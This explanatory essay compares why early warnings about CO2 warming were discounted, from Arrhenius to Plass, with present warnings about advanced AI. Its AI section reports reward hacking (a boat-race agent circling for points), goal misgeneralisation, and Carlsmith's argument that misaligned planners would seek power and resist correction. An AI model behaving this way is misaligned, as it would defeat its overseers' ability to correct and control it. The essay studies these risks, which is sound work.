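# Why early warnings of slow irreversible technological harm were discounted, and what AI risk advocates can learn

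## What CO2 warnings and AI warnings claim

An early warning is a public or official statement that a technology may cause serious harm, made before anyone can clearly observe that harm. Warnings about carbon dioxide (CO2) form one of the longest series. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that burning coal could warm the Earth, and governments were still putting off action in the 1980s. More recently, some researchers have warned about artificial intelligence (AI). They expect systems more capable than people and fear that nobody will be able to control them. Writers who have compared the two cases disagree about how similar they are. Whether the reasons people discounted the CO2 warnings also apply to the argument over AI depends on what each set of warnings claims and what would count as wrongly discounting it.

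### Carbon dioxide and the greenhouse effect

The Earth takes in energy as sunlight and loses it as heat radiation. Clouds, fine particles, snow and ice reflect about a third of the sunlight back to space. Land, sea and air absorb the rest, warm up and radiate heat. CO2 lets most sunlight through but absorbs part of the outgoing heat. With more CO2 in the air, less energy leaves than arrives (an early objection held that the CO2 already present absorbed all it could), and the planet warms until it radiates enough to restore the balance. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Allan, Arias and colleagues), a plain-language companion to the last full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, puts the imbalance since the 1970s at just over half a watt per square metre of the Earth's surface. Because the imbalance persists, between 1971 and 2018 it added up to about 25 times the primary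 energy that human society consumed. The ocean took up 91% of the excess and the air only 1%, which helps explain why warming at the surface lags behind its cause.

The warming from a given amount of CO2 depends on feedbacks. Melting sea ice uncovers darker water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. Clouds both reflect sunlight and trap heat, and for decades they were the largest source of uncertainty in the calculation. Scientists express the total effect as climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average surface temperature if the CO2 in the air doubles. Allan and colleagues credit Arrhenius with the first estimate. Their best estimate is 3°C, with at least a 90% chance that the true value lies between 2°C and 5°C.

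A doubling makes a convenient unit because each successive doubling adds roughly the same warming. If S is climate sensitivity and the concentration rises from C₀ to C and stays there, the eventual warming from CO2 is about

S × log₂(C / C₀).

The World Meteorological Organization's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026) gives an average CO2 concentration of 426.8 parts per million for 2025, or 153% of the 1750 level. For that ratio, the formula gives about 1.8°C of eventual warming if sensitivity is 3°C, 1.2°C if it is 2°C, and 3.1°C if it is 5°C. This calculation leaves out other greenhouse gases and the cooling effect of airborne particles, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast. For comparison, the annual survey *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) puts human-caused warming by 2025 at 1.37°C above the 1850–1900 average, and its current rate at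 0.27°C per decade.

The mechanism by which CO2 warms the planet is not in doubt, but after 130 years of work the upper end of the range for climate sensitivity is still two and a half times the lower end. A warning can be right about the direction of a danger long before anyone can determine how large it will be or when it will come.

The harm is hard to undo because CO2 stays in the air for so long. Plants, soils and seawater take up about half of each year's emissions, and the rest accumulates. Solomon, Plattner and colleagues (2009), in *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions*, modelled a deliberately optimistic case in which emissions grow for some decades and then stop overnight. About 50% of all the CO2 emitted is still in the air while emissions are growing, and about 20% remains after a thousand years, because seawater can absorb only a limited amount. The excess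 over the pre-industrial level of roughly 280 parts per million therefore shrinks to 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%, of its peak. If the CO2 level peaked at 800 parts per million, it would still be about 500 a millennium later.

Temperature falls even more slowly than CO2. The ocean cools the air by absorbing heat, but it absorbs less as it warms. In the model, this loss of cooling almost cancelled the effect of declining CO2, and temperatures stayed within about half a degree of the same level until the year 3000. Solomon and colleagues used that year to define "irreversible", and they did not consider technologies for removing CO2 or cooling the planet.

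Later work softens the result. Tarshish, Jeevanjee and Fung (2025), in *Cooling after net zero*, gave a median estimate that the rise in temperature would shrink by 40% over the centuries after human emissions and removals balance. The Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* (2026) describes a journal paper by Tarshish and co-authors that also finds slow cooling. Deliberately removing CO2 could in principle do more, but no method has yet been shown to work at the necessary scale. Allan and colleagues expect surface temperature to start falling within a few years of a fall in CO2 concentration, but permafrost would need decades to recover and sea level would keep rising for centuries to millennia. Researchers at Oxford's Environmental Change Institute likewise regard sea-level rise and permafrost thaw as effectively irreversible on any timescale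 that matters to people now alive.

"Irreversible" is thus accurate for CO2 only on a human timescale. CO2 is a case of slow irreversible harm, meaning harm that builds up over years and that nobody can undo on that timescale once it is obvious.

### The claim about advanced AI

Advanced AI risk is the claim that AI systems more capable than people could cause catastrophe, chiefly by escaping human control. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, three founding figures of computing, all raised versions of this idea before the technology existed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the abilities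 to undermine control and a tendency to use them that way, and people would have to have placed the systems where they can do damage.

An AI system can be "misaligned", meaning that it pursues something other than what its makers intended. Developers train modern AI by rewarding results that look right, rather than writing in its goals line by line, and the reward is often only a stand-in for what they want. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of a system that earned points for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is sound. Bengio and colleagues cite an agent trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

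The error in a toy boat race is obvious and easy to fix, but Carlsmith is concerned with systems that plan ahead, understand their situation and outperform the best people at science, strategy or persuasion. Resources, influence and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a capable planner with the wrong goal would have a reason to seek all three and to resist correction. Carlsmith contrasts this with an ordinary industrial accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not resist being cleaned up, and neither does CO2.

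Carlsmith breaks the case into six premises, each conditional on those before it. By 2070, (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems; (2) there are strong incentives to do so; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would seek it but look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems do seek power, causing damage on the order of a trillion dollars; (5) the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith estimated the probability that all six hold at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. The argument is more useful for showing where people disagree than for its final estimate, which is sensitive to small changes in the probability of each premise. If each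 premise has a 60% chance, the product is just under 5%; at 70% each, it is nearly 12%.

Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think AI will never acquire the abilities it would need to threaten humanity, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider human extinction plausible. Carlsmith concedes that the popular comparison between people facing smarter machines and chimpanzees facing people has a weakness, because engineers control much of how an AI system is made, whereas chimpanzees had no control over human evolution. Narrower systems, or systems with only short-term goals, might also be safer, but customers will want machines that can run a factory or a research programme for years.

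Competition makes that difficulty worse. A developer who delays a system for more testing bears the cost alone and may lose the market to a less careful rival. According to Bengio and colleagues, the belief that early adopters gain a lasting advantage influences deployment decisions and pressures companies to cut back on safeguards that are slow or expensive to build.

Bengio and colleagues' evidence stops before December 2025. They judged that no system existing then could cause a loss of control. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but that description of what AI can do is now out of date. In late 2026 the leading systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work alone or in large teams. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems remain imperfect.

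The AI claim has a different basis from the CO2 claim. Physicists could measure how CO2 absorbs heat long before they could measure any warming. The case for advanced AI risk combines laboratory findings about existing systems with judgements about systems that nobody has built yet. The harm would be irreversible almost by definition, because it consists of losing the ability to make corrections. It is unclear whether the harm would also be slow.

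### Three suspected causes of delay

A warning has uncertain timing when people can accept that the harm is possible but cannot say in which decade or century it would come. A 1967 calculation suggested that temperatures would rise a few degrees within the next century. *A Hyperlinked History of Climate Change Science* (Weart, 2007) recounts that the next century seemed far off, and that the groups of scientists who reviewed the matter saw no need for policy.

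Diffuse benefits make prevention politically difficult. The gains are spread thinly over many people, countries and generations, while the costs fall now on identifiable groups, who have every reason to organise against it. After the hot summer of 1988 drew wide public attention to global warming, corporations and individuals who opposed all regulation spent large sums, by Weart's account, to convince people that there was no problem.

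The third possible explanation, disciplinary gatekeeping, is an established field's power to decide whose arguments and methods count, and so to ignore or reject work from outside it. In the 1930s the amateur G. S. Callendar insisted, almost alone, that greenhouse warming was coming, while professional scientists attributed the recent warming to a mild natural cycle.

None of these examples proves that the proposed cause led people to discount the warning. Callendar's critics may have had sound technical objections that they would also have raised against a professor. Weart also mentions in passing a simpler explanation for the calm of the 1930s, that people thought further warming would be good. If so, they could have ignored a warning about it without any of the three causes.

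Weak evidence can be a good reason to wait, too. Postponing a choice until more is known has a benefit that economists call the option value of waiting. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

### Judging a warning by the evidence of its day

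A warning was wrongly discounted only if the evidence at the time justified a stronger response than the warning received. Possible responses include a reply in a journal, funding for measurements, a cheap precaution or a ban. The scientists who reviewed global warming in the late 1960s asked for more research, so they hardly ignored it. They wrongly discounted the warnings only if the evidence at the time also justified some further step.

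By this standard, people who turned out to be wrong may not have been at fault. Responding to a false alarm, a warning of harm that would not have come even if nothing had been done, can also be justified. Suppose ten warnings each have a one in ten chance of being right. On average nine will be wrong, but a precaution may still have been justified in all ten cases if its burden was small and the potential harm was large.

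Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision by what was learned afterwards, makes the standard hard to apply. In 1896 the greenhouse idea was one speculation about climate among many, and Weart does not rank it as the most plausible, though Arrhenius looks prescient in 2026. In the early 1970s some scientists expected CO2 to warm the planet while others thought that dust and smog might cool it, and temperature records for the Northern Hemisphere showed a cooling trend since the 1940s. An official reading all this could not have known which prediction would prove right. Even a careful historian who describes Callendar as a lone voice does so knowing what happened later. An effective remedy is to use dated documents and count only what their readers could have known by then.

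Studying only the ignored warnings that proved right is a form of selection bias. Suppose experts hear a hundred warnings, ten of them true, and dismiss nine in every ten regardless of merit. They dismiss nine true warnings and eighty-one false ones. A historian who collects only the nine true ones will find that experts dismissed every one, and may start to treat dismissal as a sign of truth. But one in ten of the ninety dismissed warnings was true, the same proportion as in the original hundred, so the dismissals were no evidence of whether a warning was true.

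Published papers show which arguments scientists made, when they made them, and which objections they thought worth answering, but seldom who in government read them. Government and company files are better for that, since a memorandum can show what information a president or board had on a particular day. But files survive unevenly, and company papers often surface because somebody went looking for damaging ones. Researchers can also compare old projections with later temperatures. A close match is evidence that the method was sound, but it doesn't show that a reader in 1975 had grounds to trust the method before the results came in.

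Comparisons with other hazards, including false alarms, are the main protection against selection bias, but the cases differ in many ways at once. Economic theory can show when waiting is sensible, given the costs, the odds and the prospects of learning more, but not what the people concerned were actually thinking. Experiments come closest to isolating a cause, because the experimenter can vary how distant or uncertain a harm is and hold the rest constant. However, their subjects do not have to face voters or find the money to act. For AI there are forecasts, expert surveys and tests of current systems, but no finished record of outcomes to check them against. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, covers a period that runs to 2070.

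## How specialists answered the CO2 calculation, 1896–1956

Within five years of the first calculation of CO2 warming, several specialists had examined it and decided it was wrong. Their colleagues repeated the reasons for half a century. A laboratory measurement in Uppsala suggested that extra CO2 would absorb hardly any more heat. The belief that water vapour already blocked the same heat was even more persuasive. Both arguments were mistaken, but a physicist in 1900 could reasonably have accepted them.

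### Arrhenius and the ice ages

Two people had shown before Arrhenius that CO2 absorbs heat. In 1856 Eunice Foote, an American painter and amateur scientist, measured how much a glass tube of the gas warmed in the sun. She suggested that the Earth would have been warmer whenever the air held more CO2. Three years later John Tyndall, an Irish physicist in London, tested which gases absorb infrared radiation, the invisible heat that the ground gives off. According to *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), part of Weart's history for the American Institute of Physics, scientists ignored Foote's short note and Tyndall did not know of it.

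Arrhenius wanted to explain the ice ages. If the air had once held much less CO2, the Earth might have been cold enough for glaciers to cover northern Europe. Anderson, Hawkins and Jones describe his test of this idea in *CO2, the greenhouse effect and global warming*. He divided the Earth between 70°N and 60°S into strips ten degrees of latitude wide, and for each strip and season he balanced the sunlight coming in against the heat going out. He estimated the absorption by CO2 and water vapour from the American physicist Samuel Langley's measurements of radiation from the full moon at different heights above the horizon. He also allowed for the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which adds to the warming. He repeated the sums for six levels of CO2, from two-thirds of the level of his day to three times as much, and the work took up to a year. He calculated that doubling the CO2 would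 warm the Earth by 5–6°C, and that reducing it to 55–62% of its existing level would cool the Earth by 4–5°C, enough for an ice age.

A specialist in 1900 had good reason to distrust Arrhenius's estimate of the warming from a doubling of CO2. It is at or above the top of the modern range for climate sensitivity, 2°C to 5°C. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the cause was Langley's instrument, which was accurate only at wavelengths below 3 micrometres, while the CO2 band that matters most for the Earth's heat is near 15 micrometres. Weart's 1997 article *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* calls the calculations "almost worthless" and credits Arrhenius at best with showing that the effect might be large enough to matter.

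Arrhenius predicted warming but welcomed it, so even readers who accepted his whole argument had no reason to burn less coal. His colleague Arvid Högbom had worked out that industry was adding CO2 to the air about as fast as natural processes were, which meant that the amount in the air might increase. Arrhenius thought it would take about three thousand years to double. In an 1896 lecture he said that the warming would let later generations live "under a warmer sky". In a popular 1908 book, quoted in Distillations' *Future Calculations*, he hoped for "more equable and better climates" and bigger harvests. The Swedish meteorologist Nils Ekholm thought people might learn to regulate the climate and prevent the next ice age, and the German chemist Walther Nernst imagined setting fire to useless coal seams to warm the planet.

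### Koch's tube

The challenge came from Knut Ångström, a physicist at Uppsala. In 1896 he had carried two glass tubes up a mountain on Tenerife, one filled with air and the other with CO2, and passed sunlight through both. At 3,252 metres he could find no extra absorption in the CO2, and he was sure he would have noticed a difference of 1.5%. He concluded that the air overhead had already removed nearly all the sunlight that CO2 could absorb.

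The Earth's heat has longer wavelengths, so it needed a separate test. Ångström's 1900 paper, *Ueber die Bedeutung des Wasserdampfes und der Kohlensaure bei der Absorption*, gave the first results from J. Koch, who worked in the same institute. Koch filled a 30-centimetre tube with CO2 and passed radiation from a black surface at 100°C through it. The gas absorbed about 10% of the radiation. When Koch lowered the pressure by a third, which left a third less gas in the tube, the absorption changed by at most 0.4% of the total radiation. Ångström inferred that all the CO2 in the atmosphere could absorb no more than about 16% of the Earth's heat, and that this share would hardly change unless the CO2 fell below a fifth of its existing level.

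He also criticized Arrhenius's data, which came from Langley's measurements of the moon's radiation. That radiation is so weak that Langley had to open the slit of his instrument wide, which blurred neighbouring wavelengths together and made it impossible to separate CO2 from water vapour. Arrhenius concluded that CO2 absorbed across most of the infrared, where direct measurements showed three bands, and that even a very dry atmosphere held back about 60% of the Earth's heat. The criticism of his data was largely fair. Anderson and colleagues trace Arrhenius's high figure to the same measurements.

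In *Knut Angstrom on Atmospheric Absorption*, a summary of Ångström's work published in the American *Monthly Weather Review* in June 1901, Very and Abbe (1901) told geologists that Arrhenius's hypothesis "evidently fails in the light of present knowledge". They also noted that Ångström had given no figure for how much of the Earth's heat water vapour absorbs. He had written that, as far as he knew, nobody had measured it. The American geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who had built his own theory of the ice ages on CO2, accepted the refutation and turned to other questions.

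### Why saturation seemed decisive, and why it fails

A gas is saturated when it already absorbs practically all the radiation in its bands. Suppose a certain amount of CO2 lets through 1% of the heat at some wavelength. Twice as much lets through 1% of that 1%, or 0.01%, so absorption rises only from 99% to 99.99%. Koch's tube held less CO2 than a column of air reaching to the top of the atmosphere, so if the tube was close to saturation, the atmosphere had to be well past it.

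Water vapour seemed to rule out any effect from CO2. It is much more plentiful than CO2, and on the crude spectrographs of the time the two gases appeared to absorb the same wavelengths. If water vapour already blocked those wavelengths completely, CO2 could not block any more radiation.

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives how much of the ground's heat passes straight through the atmosphere. The Earth's temperature depends on how much heat leaves the top of the atmosphere, and much of that heat comes from the air itself, because a gas that absorbs infrared also emits it.

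At the wavelengths that CO2 absorbs strongly, heat radiated from the ground travels only a short way before the gas absorbs it. The warmed air radiates heat up and down, and the next layer absorbs what reaches it. Heat moves up from layer to layer this way until the air is so thin that too little CO2 remains overhead to stop it from escaping to space. Adding CO2 puts more gas above that level, so less radiation escapes from there and the heat has to rise higher before it can leave. In the lower atmosphere, higher air is colder and so radiates less. The Earth then loses less heat than it receives, and the ground and air warm together.

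Saturation near the ground therefore makes no difference. As the climate physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert told a reader of the website RealClimate (2007), the extra molecules matter in the high layers, where there was not enough CO2 to absorb everything. The air there is too dry for water vapour to mask them. Weart and Pierrehumbert (2007), in *A Saturated Gassy Argument*, were still answering people who used the old saturation argument to dispute human-caused warming.

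Koch had also measured badly. According to AIP, a modern calculation gives a drop in absorption of about 1% of the radiation, more than twice his upper limit. Ångström was treating the atmosphere as a single slab, so he would probably have dismissed 1% too, even though a change of that size in the planet's heat balance is serious.

He almost saw past this. On the last page of his paper he remarked that with less CO2, complete absorption would take a thicker layer of air, so the heat would spread a little further through the atmosphere. The American physicist W. J. Humphreys, who denied that doubling the CO2 could appreciably change the temperature, conceded in 1920 that it would affect "the vertical distribution or location of the absorption". Both men noticed that the absorption would move, but neither worked out what that would mean at the top of the atmosphere.

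In 1901 Arrhenius published a long reply that was scathing about Koch's measurement. He argued that absorption in the upper layers of the atmosphere was what counted, that those layers contained little water vapour, and that the absorption bands of water vapour and CO2 did not entirely overlap. He was right on all these points, but other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood the paper.

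### Hulburt and Callendar

In 1929 the British meteorologist George Simpson said it was generally accepted that changes in CO2 had no appreciable effect on climate. The historian Fleming, in *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climate Change*, lists Simpson's three reasons: CO2's absorption band was too narrow to matter, the CO2 already in the air had its full effect, and water vapour overlapped the band and dominated it.

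Two years later E. O. Hulburt, a physicist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, found otherwise. He complained that investigators had wanted to map the fine structure of the absorption bands, which was useful for testing quantum theory, and had neglected how strongly the gases absorb. He calculated that doubling CO2 would raise temperatures by about 4°C, and judged the CO2 theory of the ice ages "a possible theory". He also allowed for convection, the heat that rising air carries upwards, a step that another AIP essay counts as pioneering. The paper appeared in the *Physical Review*, which few meteorologists read, and hardly anyone noticed it.

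Guy Stewart Callendar, a steam engineer who studied meteorology in his spare time, had a more attentive audience. In February 1938 he presented a paper to the Royal Meteorological Society in London. According to the magazine Nautilus, he began by acknowledging that few scientists would believe people could influence "phenomena of so vast a scale". The climate scientist David Archer, who reprinted the paper with a commentary, *The Sky is Rising!* (2011), regards Callendar's paper as three papers in one.

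Callendar sorted through old measurements and concluded that the CO2 in the air had risen by about 10% since the 1890s. His values were very close to those scientists later obtained from air trapped in polar ice.

Callendar claimed that doubling CO2 would warm the surface by 2°C. AIP credits him with understanding that more CO2 raises the height at which the crucial absorption takes place, but Archer considers his calculation a step backward from Arrhenius's in some ways. Callendar held the air temperature fixed, added up the extra heat radiated down to the ground, and left out the water vapour that warming would add.

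Callendar's remaining claim was that the Earth had warmed. Working by hand, he combined the records of 147 weather stations and found a rise of about 0.3°C in fifty years. Ed Hawkins, writing on Climate Lab Book, compared this record with modern ones and found that it fell within their margin of error. Hawkins reports that Callendar attributed about half of the rise to CO2, while Perkowitz (2021), in *The unconventional scientist who predicted that rising carbon dioxide levels would change the climate*, puts the share at two-thirds.

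Simpson, who was in the audience, called the match between CO2 and temperature "rather a coincidence", and added that a non-expert could not properly understand how the circulation of the air affects the absorption of radiation. The remark was condescending, but Callendar had ignored convection, which was a real flaw. Hulburt had accounted for convection seven years earlier and still found a large warming, but he published in a journal that meteorologists did not read.

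Another discussant asked for more on how carbon moves between air, sea and living things. Callendar replied that his notes on this were eight times as long as the rest of the paper and that he had no room to publish them. Archer considers the treatment of carbon exchange the thinnest part of the work and thinks Callendar should have cut something else.

Other critics doubted that CO2 had risen at all. The old readings varied with the wind, and nineteenth-century observers had found more of the gas near a flock of sheep and less in London on a bank holiday. Many scientists also expected the oceans to absorb any surplus. Clouds were another difficulty, because warmer air holds more moisture, which might form more clouds and reflect more sunlight. Callendar admitted that nobody could reliably calculate this effect.

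Most scientists still found the water vapour objection decisive. A US Weather Bureau publication of 1941 called it a "fatal blow" to the CO2 theory. Callendar answered that the laboratory spectra were badly incomplete and that parts of the CO2 bands did not overlap with those of water vapour. He persuaded some scientists, or at least got them to keep an open mind. The standard view had not changed by 1951, when C. E. P. Brooks reviewed the subject in the American Meteorological Society's *Compendium of Meteorology*. He wrote that the CO2 theory "was never widely accepted" and that scientists had abandoned it on finding that "all the long-wave radiation absorbed by CO2 is also absorbed by water vapor".

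Weart judges in the AIP history that the scientists who brushed Callendar aside "were reasoning well enough". The physics of the day could not show whether more CO2 would make much difference. The critics were also right about the recent warming, since later research attributes the rise up to 1940 mainly to some natural fluctuation. Archer says human influence emerged from natural variability in the 1970s. Callendar was right that CO2 was increasing and that it warms the Earth, but he was wrong to think that temperature records had already proved it.

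Callendar's critics were also too confident. The Weather Bureau's author asserted that "no probable increase in atmospheric CO2" could materially affect the balance of radiation, but physicists had barely measured the absorption on which that claim depended. In 1938 Callendar had to take his absorption data from papers of 1905 and 1911, and Weart found that hardly anyone had measured the intensity of the bands even by the early 1950s. The evidence justified rejecting Callendar's proof but not closing the question, and the proportionate response would have been to measure the absorption again.

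### Did meteorologists keep outsiders out?

Simpson's remark about non-experts suggests disciplinary gatekeeping, and there is other evidence of it. Foote was an unknown woman working far from the centres of science. Hulburt published in the wrong journal for his purpose. Perkowitz suspects that Callendar's critics held it against him that he worked alone, at home and across several fields.

Arrhenius is hard to fit into this explanation, because he was a professor when he published the calculation and won the Nobel Prize for chemistry in 1903. By 1901 he had published the correct reply to Ångström, but it had no more effect than Hulburt's paper did thirty years later. Ekholm, a meteorologist, had also explained why the height from which heat escapes is crucial. Their argument was not seriously considered, even though Arrhenius was eminent and Ekholm worked in the field.

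Meteorologists let Callendar address their society and printed his paper together with the discussion. Textbooks of the 1940s and 1950s routinely mentioned his work, and he produced about three dozen more papers before he died in 1964. Callendar's status as an engineer may well explain Simpson's tone, but it doesn't explain his objections, because Simpson had set out his case against CO2 nine years before the meeting.

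The delay was due more to neglect than to exclusion. Into the 1950s, by Weart's account, climatology was a minor branch of meteorology that compiled weather statistics for farmers and engineers. The physicists who had the instruments wanted to know the positions of spectral lines and had little use for their strengths. Nobody was responsible for checking the saturation argument, and an ambitious scientist had little to gain from doing so. According to AIP, the few people who looked into climate change mostly assumed that the climate regulates itself and that any departure from normal is temporary.

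Specialists had no alarming reason to examine the CO2 theory more closely. Callendar, like Arrhenius, predicted warming but did not present it as a danger. He expected better crops at the northern edge of cultivation and, in a phrase that the University of Reading quotes, no return of the "deadly glaciers". In these decades, specialists rejected an explanation of past climates that also predicted benefits from warming, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would have treated a claim of danger.

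### New spectra

During the Second World War and the Cold War, American military agencies paid for research that interest in climate had not prompted. They wanted to know how infrared radiation travels through air, which mattered more to weapons engineers than to meteorologists. Physicists learned that the old experiments were misleading because they used gas at sea-level pressure, where each spectral line broadens until it merges with its neighbours into a solid band. At the low pressures of the upper atmosphere, the band separates into narrow lines, and radiation passes through the gaps between them. Physicists also found that the most important CO2 lines do not lie exactly on top of the water vapour lines.

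In 1952 the theoretical physicist Lewis Kaplan used these findings in a long numerical computation and showed that adding CO2 to the upper atmosphere must change the balance of radiation. He did not show what would happen at the ground, which required working through the infrared spectrum point by point and the atmosphere layer by layer.

The physicist Gilbert Plass normally made calculations for weapons engineers. For *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climatic Change* (1956), he used one of the new digital computers to calculate the radiation passing up and down at every kilometre from the surface to a height of 75 kilometres, for three concentrations of CO2. He calculated that doubling the CO2 would warm the surface by 3.6°C under a clear sky and by 2.5°C with average cloud cover.

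Plass's results refuted each of Simpson's reasons. Simpson had thought the CO2 band too narrow, but Plass found that weak lines far from its centre had an important influence. Simpson had also thought that the existing gas already had its full effect, whereas Plass calculated that the effect kept growing, roughly with the square root of the concentration over much of the band.

As for water vapour, Plass pointed out that it thins out with height much faster than CO2 does. Even where the two gases mix, their lines fall at random with respect to each other, and in that case the share of radiation that gets through both is nearly the product of the shares that get through each:

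share through both ≈ share through CO2 × share through water vapour.

If water vapour lets through 50% of the radiation at some group of wavelengths and CO2 lets through 40%, together they let through 20%. If more CO2 lowers its figure to 30%, together they let through 15%. Water vapour therefore weakens the effect of the added CO2 but does not cancel it. Plass estimated that water vapour reduced the warming by no more than 20%, and that CO2 absorption lines outside the range he had covered would offset at least part of that reduction.

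Plass's temperatures were much less secure than the radiation results behind them. To convert radiation into temperature, he assumed that the surface sends an additional 2.3 watts per square metre to space for each degree it warms. He admitted that nobody could calculate this number accurately without a detailed study of water vapour, and that an accurate value would mean rescaling all his temperatures. He also left out any change in water vapour or cloud as the Earth warmed. The meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby expected "many strong revisions", and Kaplan became the chief critic of the figures. Plass's 3.6°C falls inside the modern range partly by luck. But after 1956 nobody could dismiss CO2 warming on spectroscopic grounds alone.

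Like Hulburt and Callendar, Plass and Kaplan were not climatologists. But they had laboratory data and computers that the earlier men lacked, which further suggests that poor evidence had held the theory back more than professional boundaries had. Unlike Arrhenius and Callendar, Plass wrote that the warming could become "a serious problem to future generations", though not for several centuries.

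## Why the danger was placed centuries away, and what moved it closer

Plass's estimate of several centuries was shorter than most earlier ones. Each writer had to guess how fast people would burn fuel and how much of the resulting CO2 would stay in the air. Before 1959 nearly everyone assumed that emissions would hold steady, and most scientists also believed that the oceans would soon absorb the excess. Both assumptions made the danger seem so distant that few people thought it worth discussing.

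### From three thousand years to forty

Arrhenius based his estimate of three thousand years on the coal burned in a single year, 1896. As AIP recounts, that coal would raise the amount of CO2 in the air by scarcely a thousandth, and he assumed that industry would continue at the same rate. Högbom calculated that the sea would absorb five-sixths of any extra CO2, and doubted that the level in the air would ever double. (Archer's commentary *The Sky is Rising!* gives Arrhenius's figure as 1,000 years, which is how long doubling would take at a thousandth a year if all the gas stayed in the air.) By 1908 the world was burning so much more coal that Arrhenius wrote of warming within a few centuries. Twelve years of industrial growth had removed most of the expected delay, yet later writers still assumed that emissions would continue at their current rate.

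According to a well-known 1924 estimate, CO2 in the air would take 500 years to double, even if the oceans absorbed none of it. In a monograph published the same year and quoted by Weart, Alfred Lotka called the sea "a vast equalizer" that absorbs 95% of the CO2 entering the air. As late as 1948, a respected expert wrote that the carbon cycle's "self-regulating mechanisms" could cope with the carbon from fuel.

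Callendar was closer to the truth about the ocean. He argued that its thin surface layer would soon fill up with CO2 and that the deep water would take thousands of years to come into contact with the air. His projections used turnover times of 2,000 and 5,000 years, while a modern estimate is about 1,000. But he held emissions constant, so his curves rise far more slowly than CO2 actually did.

Plass made the same choice in *Carbon Dioxide and the Climate* (1956), published in the magazine American Scientist. He calculated that if all the CO2 from burning fuel stayed in the air, it would raise the atmosphere's CO2 by 30% and warm the Earth by 1.1°C each century. He noted that the rate of burning was increasing every year, but left the increase out of the calculation.

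The oceanographer Roger Revelle and the chemist Hans Suess predicted even less. Their paper *Carbon dioxide exchange between atmosphere and ocean* (1957) included a projection in which CO2 levelled off after a few centuries, at most 40% higher. They also warned that the accumulation might become significant within decades if fuel burning kept growing exponentially, which their projection assumed it would not.

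Two years later the Stockholm meteorologists Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson built exponential growth into the calculation and expected a rise of about 25% by 2000. This put a large change within the lifetime of people already born. Rodhe (2013), in *Bert Bolin (1925–2007)*, calls the estimate "surprisingly realistic", since it came before anyone had clearly documented a rise. Its accuracy depends on the starting point. Science News' *Science Past from the issue of May 9, 1959* gives the forecast as a rise over the 150 years to 2000. From that baseline it was probably too low, because RealClimate (2010) cites a rise of 37% since pre-industrial times. *Roger Revelle's Discovery*, another AIP essay, says that CO2 reached the 25% mark only in 2010, which fits a count from the 1950s level.

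### What growth does to a date

A simple calculation separates the two errors. Suppose fuel burning in the first year adds a fraction a of the CO2 already in the air, and a share f of each year's emissions stays there. If emissions are constant, the CO2 doubles after

T = 1 / (a × f) years.

If emissions grow at a rate g per year, it doubles after

T = ln(1 + g / (a × f)) / g years.

For Arrhenius's thousandth a year, and growth of 3%, the doubling times are:

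| Share that stays in the air | Constant emissions | Emissions growing 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 years | about 115 years |
| Half | 2,000 years | about 137 years |
| One-sixth (Högbom) | 6,000 years | about 173 years |
| One-twentieth (Lotka) | 20,000 years | about 213 years |

If half the emitted CO2 leaves the air, doubling the amount in the air takes a thousand years longer with constant emissions, but only 23 years longer with emissions that grow by 3% a year, because emissions double in 23 years at that rate. Assuming steady emissions was therefore a much larger error than misjudging how much CO2 the ocean absorbs. But the ocean still mattered. If only a twentieth of the CO2 stayed in the air, as Lotka thought, doubling the amount there would require burning enough fuel to release twenty times what the air already holds. Plass estimated that the known reserves of coal and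 oil could release about seventeen times what the air holds, so the fuel would have run out before the CO2 doubled.

Growth of 3% a year is a reasonable figure for the period. In 1959 Bolin said that burning was adding about half a percent a year, five times the 1896 figure, which implies average growth of roughly 2.6% a year. Growth was faster after the Second World War. The National Academies' *Energy and Climate* (1977) reports that fossil fuel use grew by 4% a year for the quarter-century before 1974. CO2 does rise faster in the example than it did in reality. Counted from 1896, the example's first two dates are 2011 and 2033, but in 2025 CO2 was only 53% above its 1750 level.

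Nobody in 1924 could have known that emissions would keep growing, but assuming they would stay constant was also a forecast, and the fuel statistics gave it little support. A careful writer could have given two dates, one assuming growth and one assuming constant emissions, and the gap between them would have shown how uncertain the timing was.

### Why the sea absorbs so little at first

The belief that the oceans would absorb the surplus was harder to refute because it started from a fact. According to the IPCC (2007), the pre-industrial ocean held about 60 times as much carbon as the air. If new CO2 spread in that proportion, less than 2% of it would stay in the air.

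The first measurements seemed to confirm this. Cosmic rays produce carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in the upper atmosphere. Coal and oil are so old that they have none left, so burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the air. In 1955 Suess measured this dilution in recently grown wood, found it was barely 1%, and concluded that the sea was taking up most of the new CO2. He and Revelle then estimated that an average CO2 molecule spends about ten years in the air before it dissolves in the sea, and that the oceans turn over in several hundred years. Two other teams got similar results.

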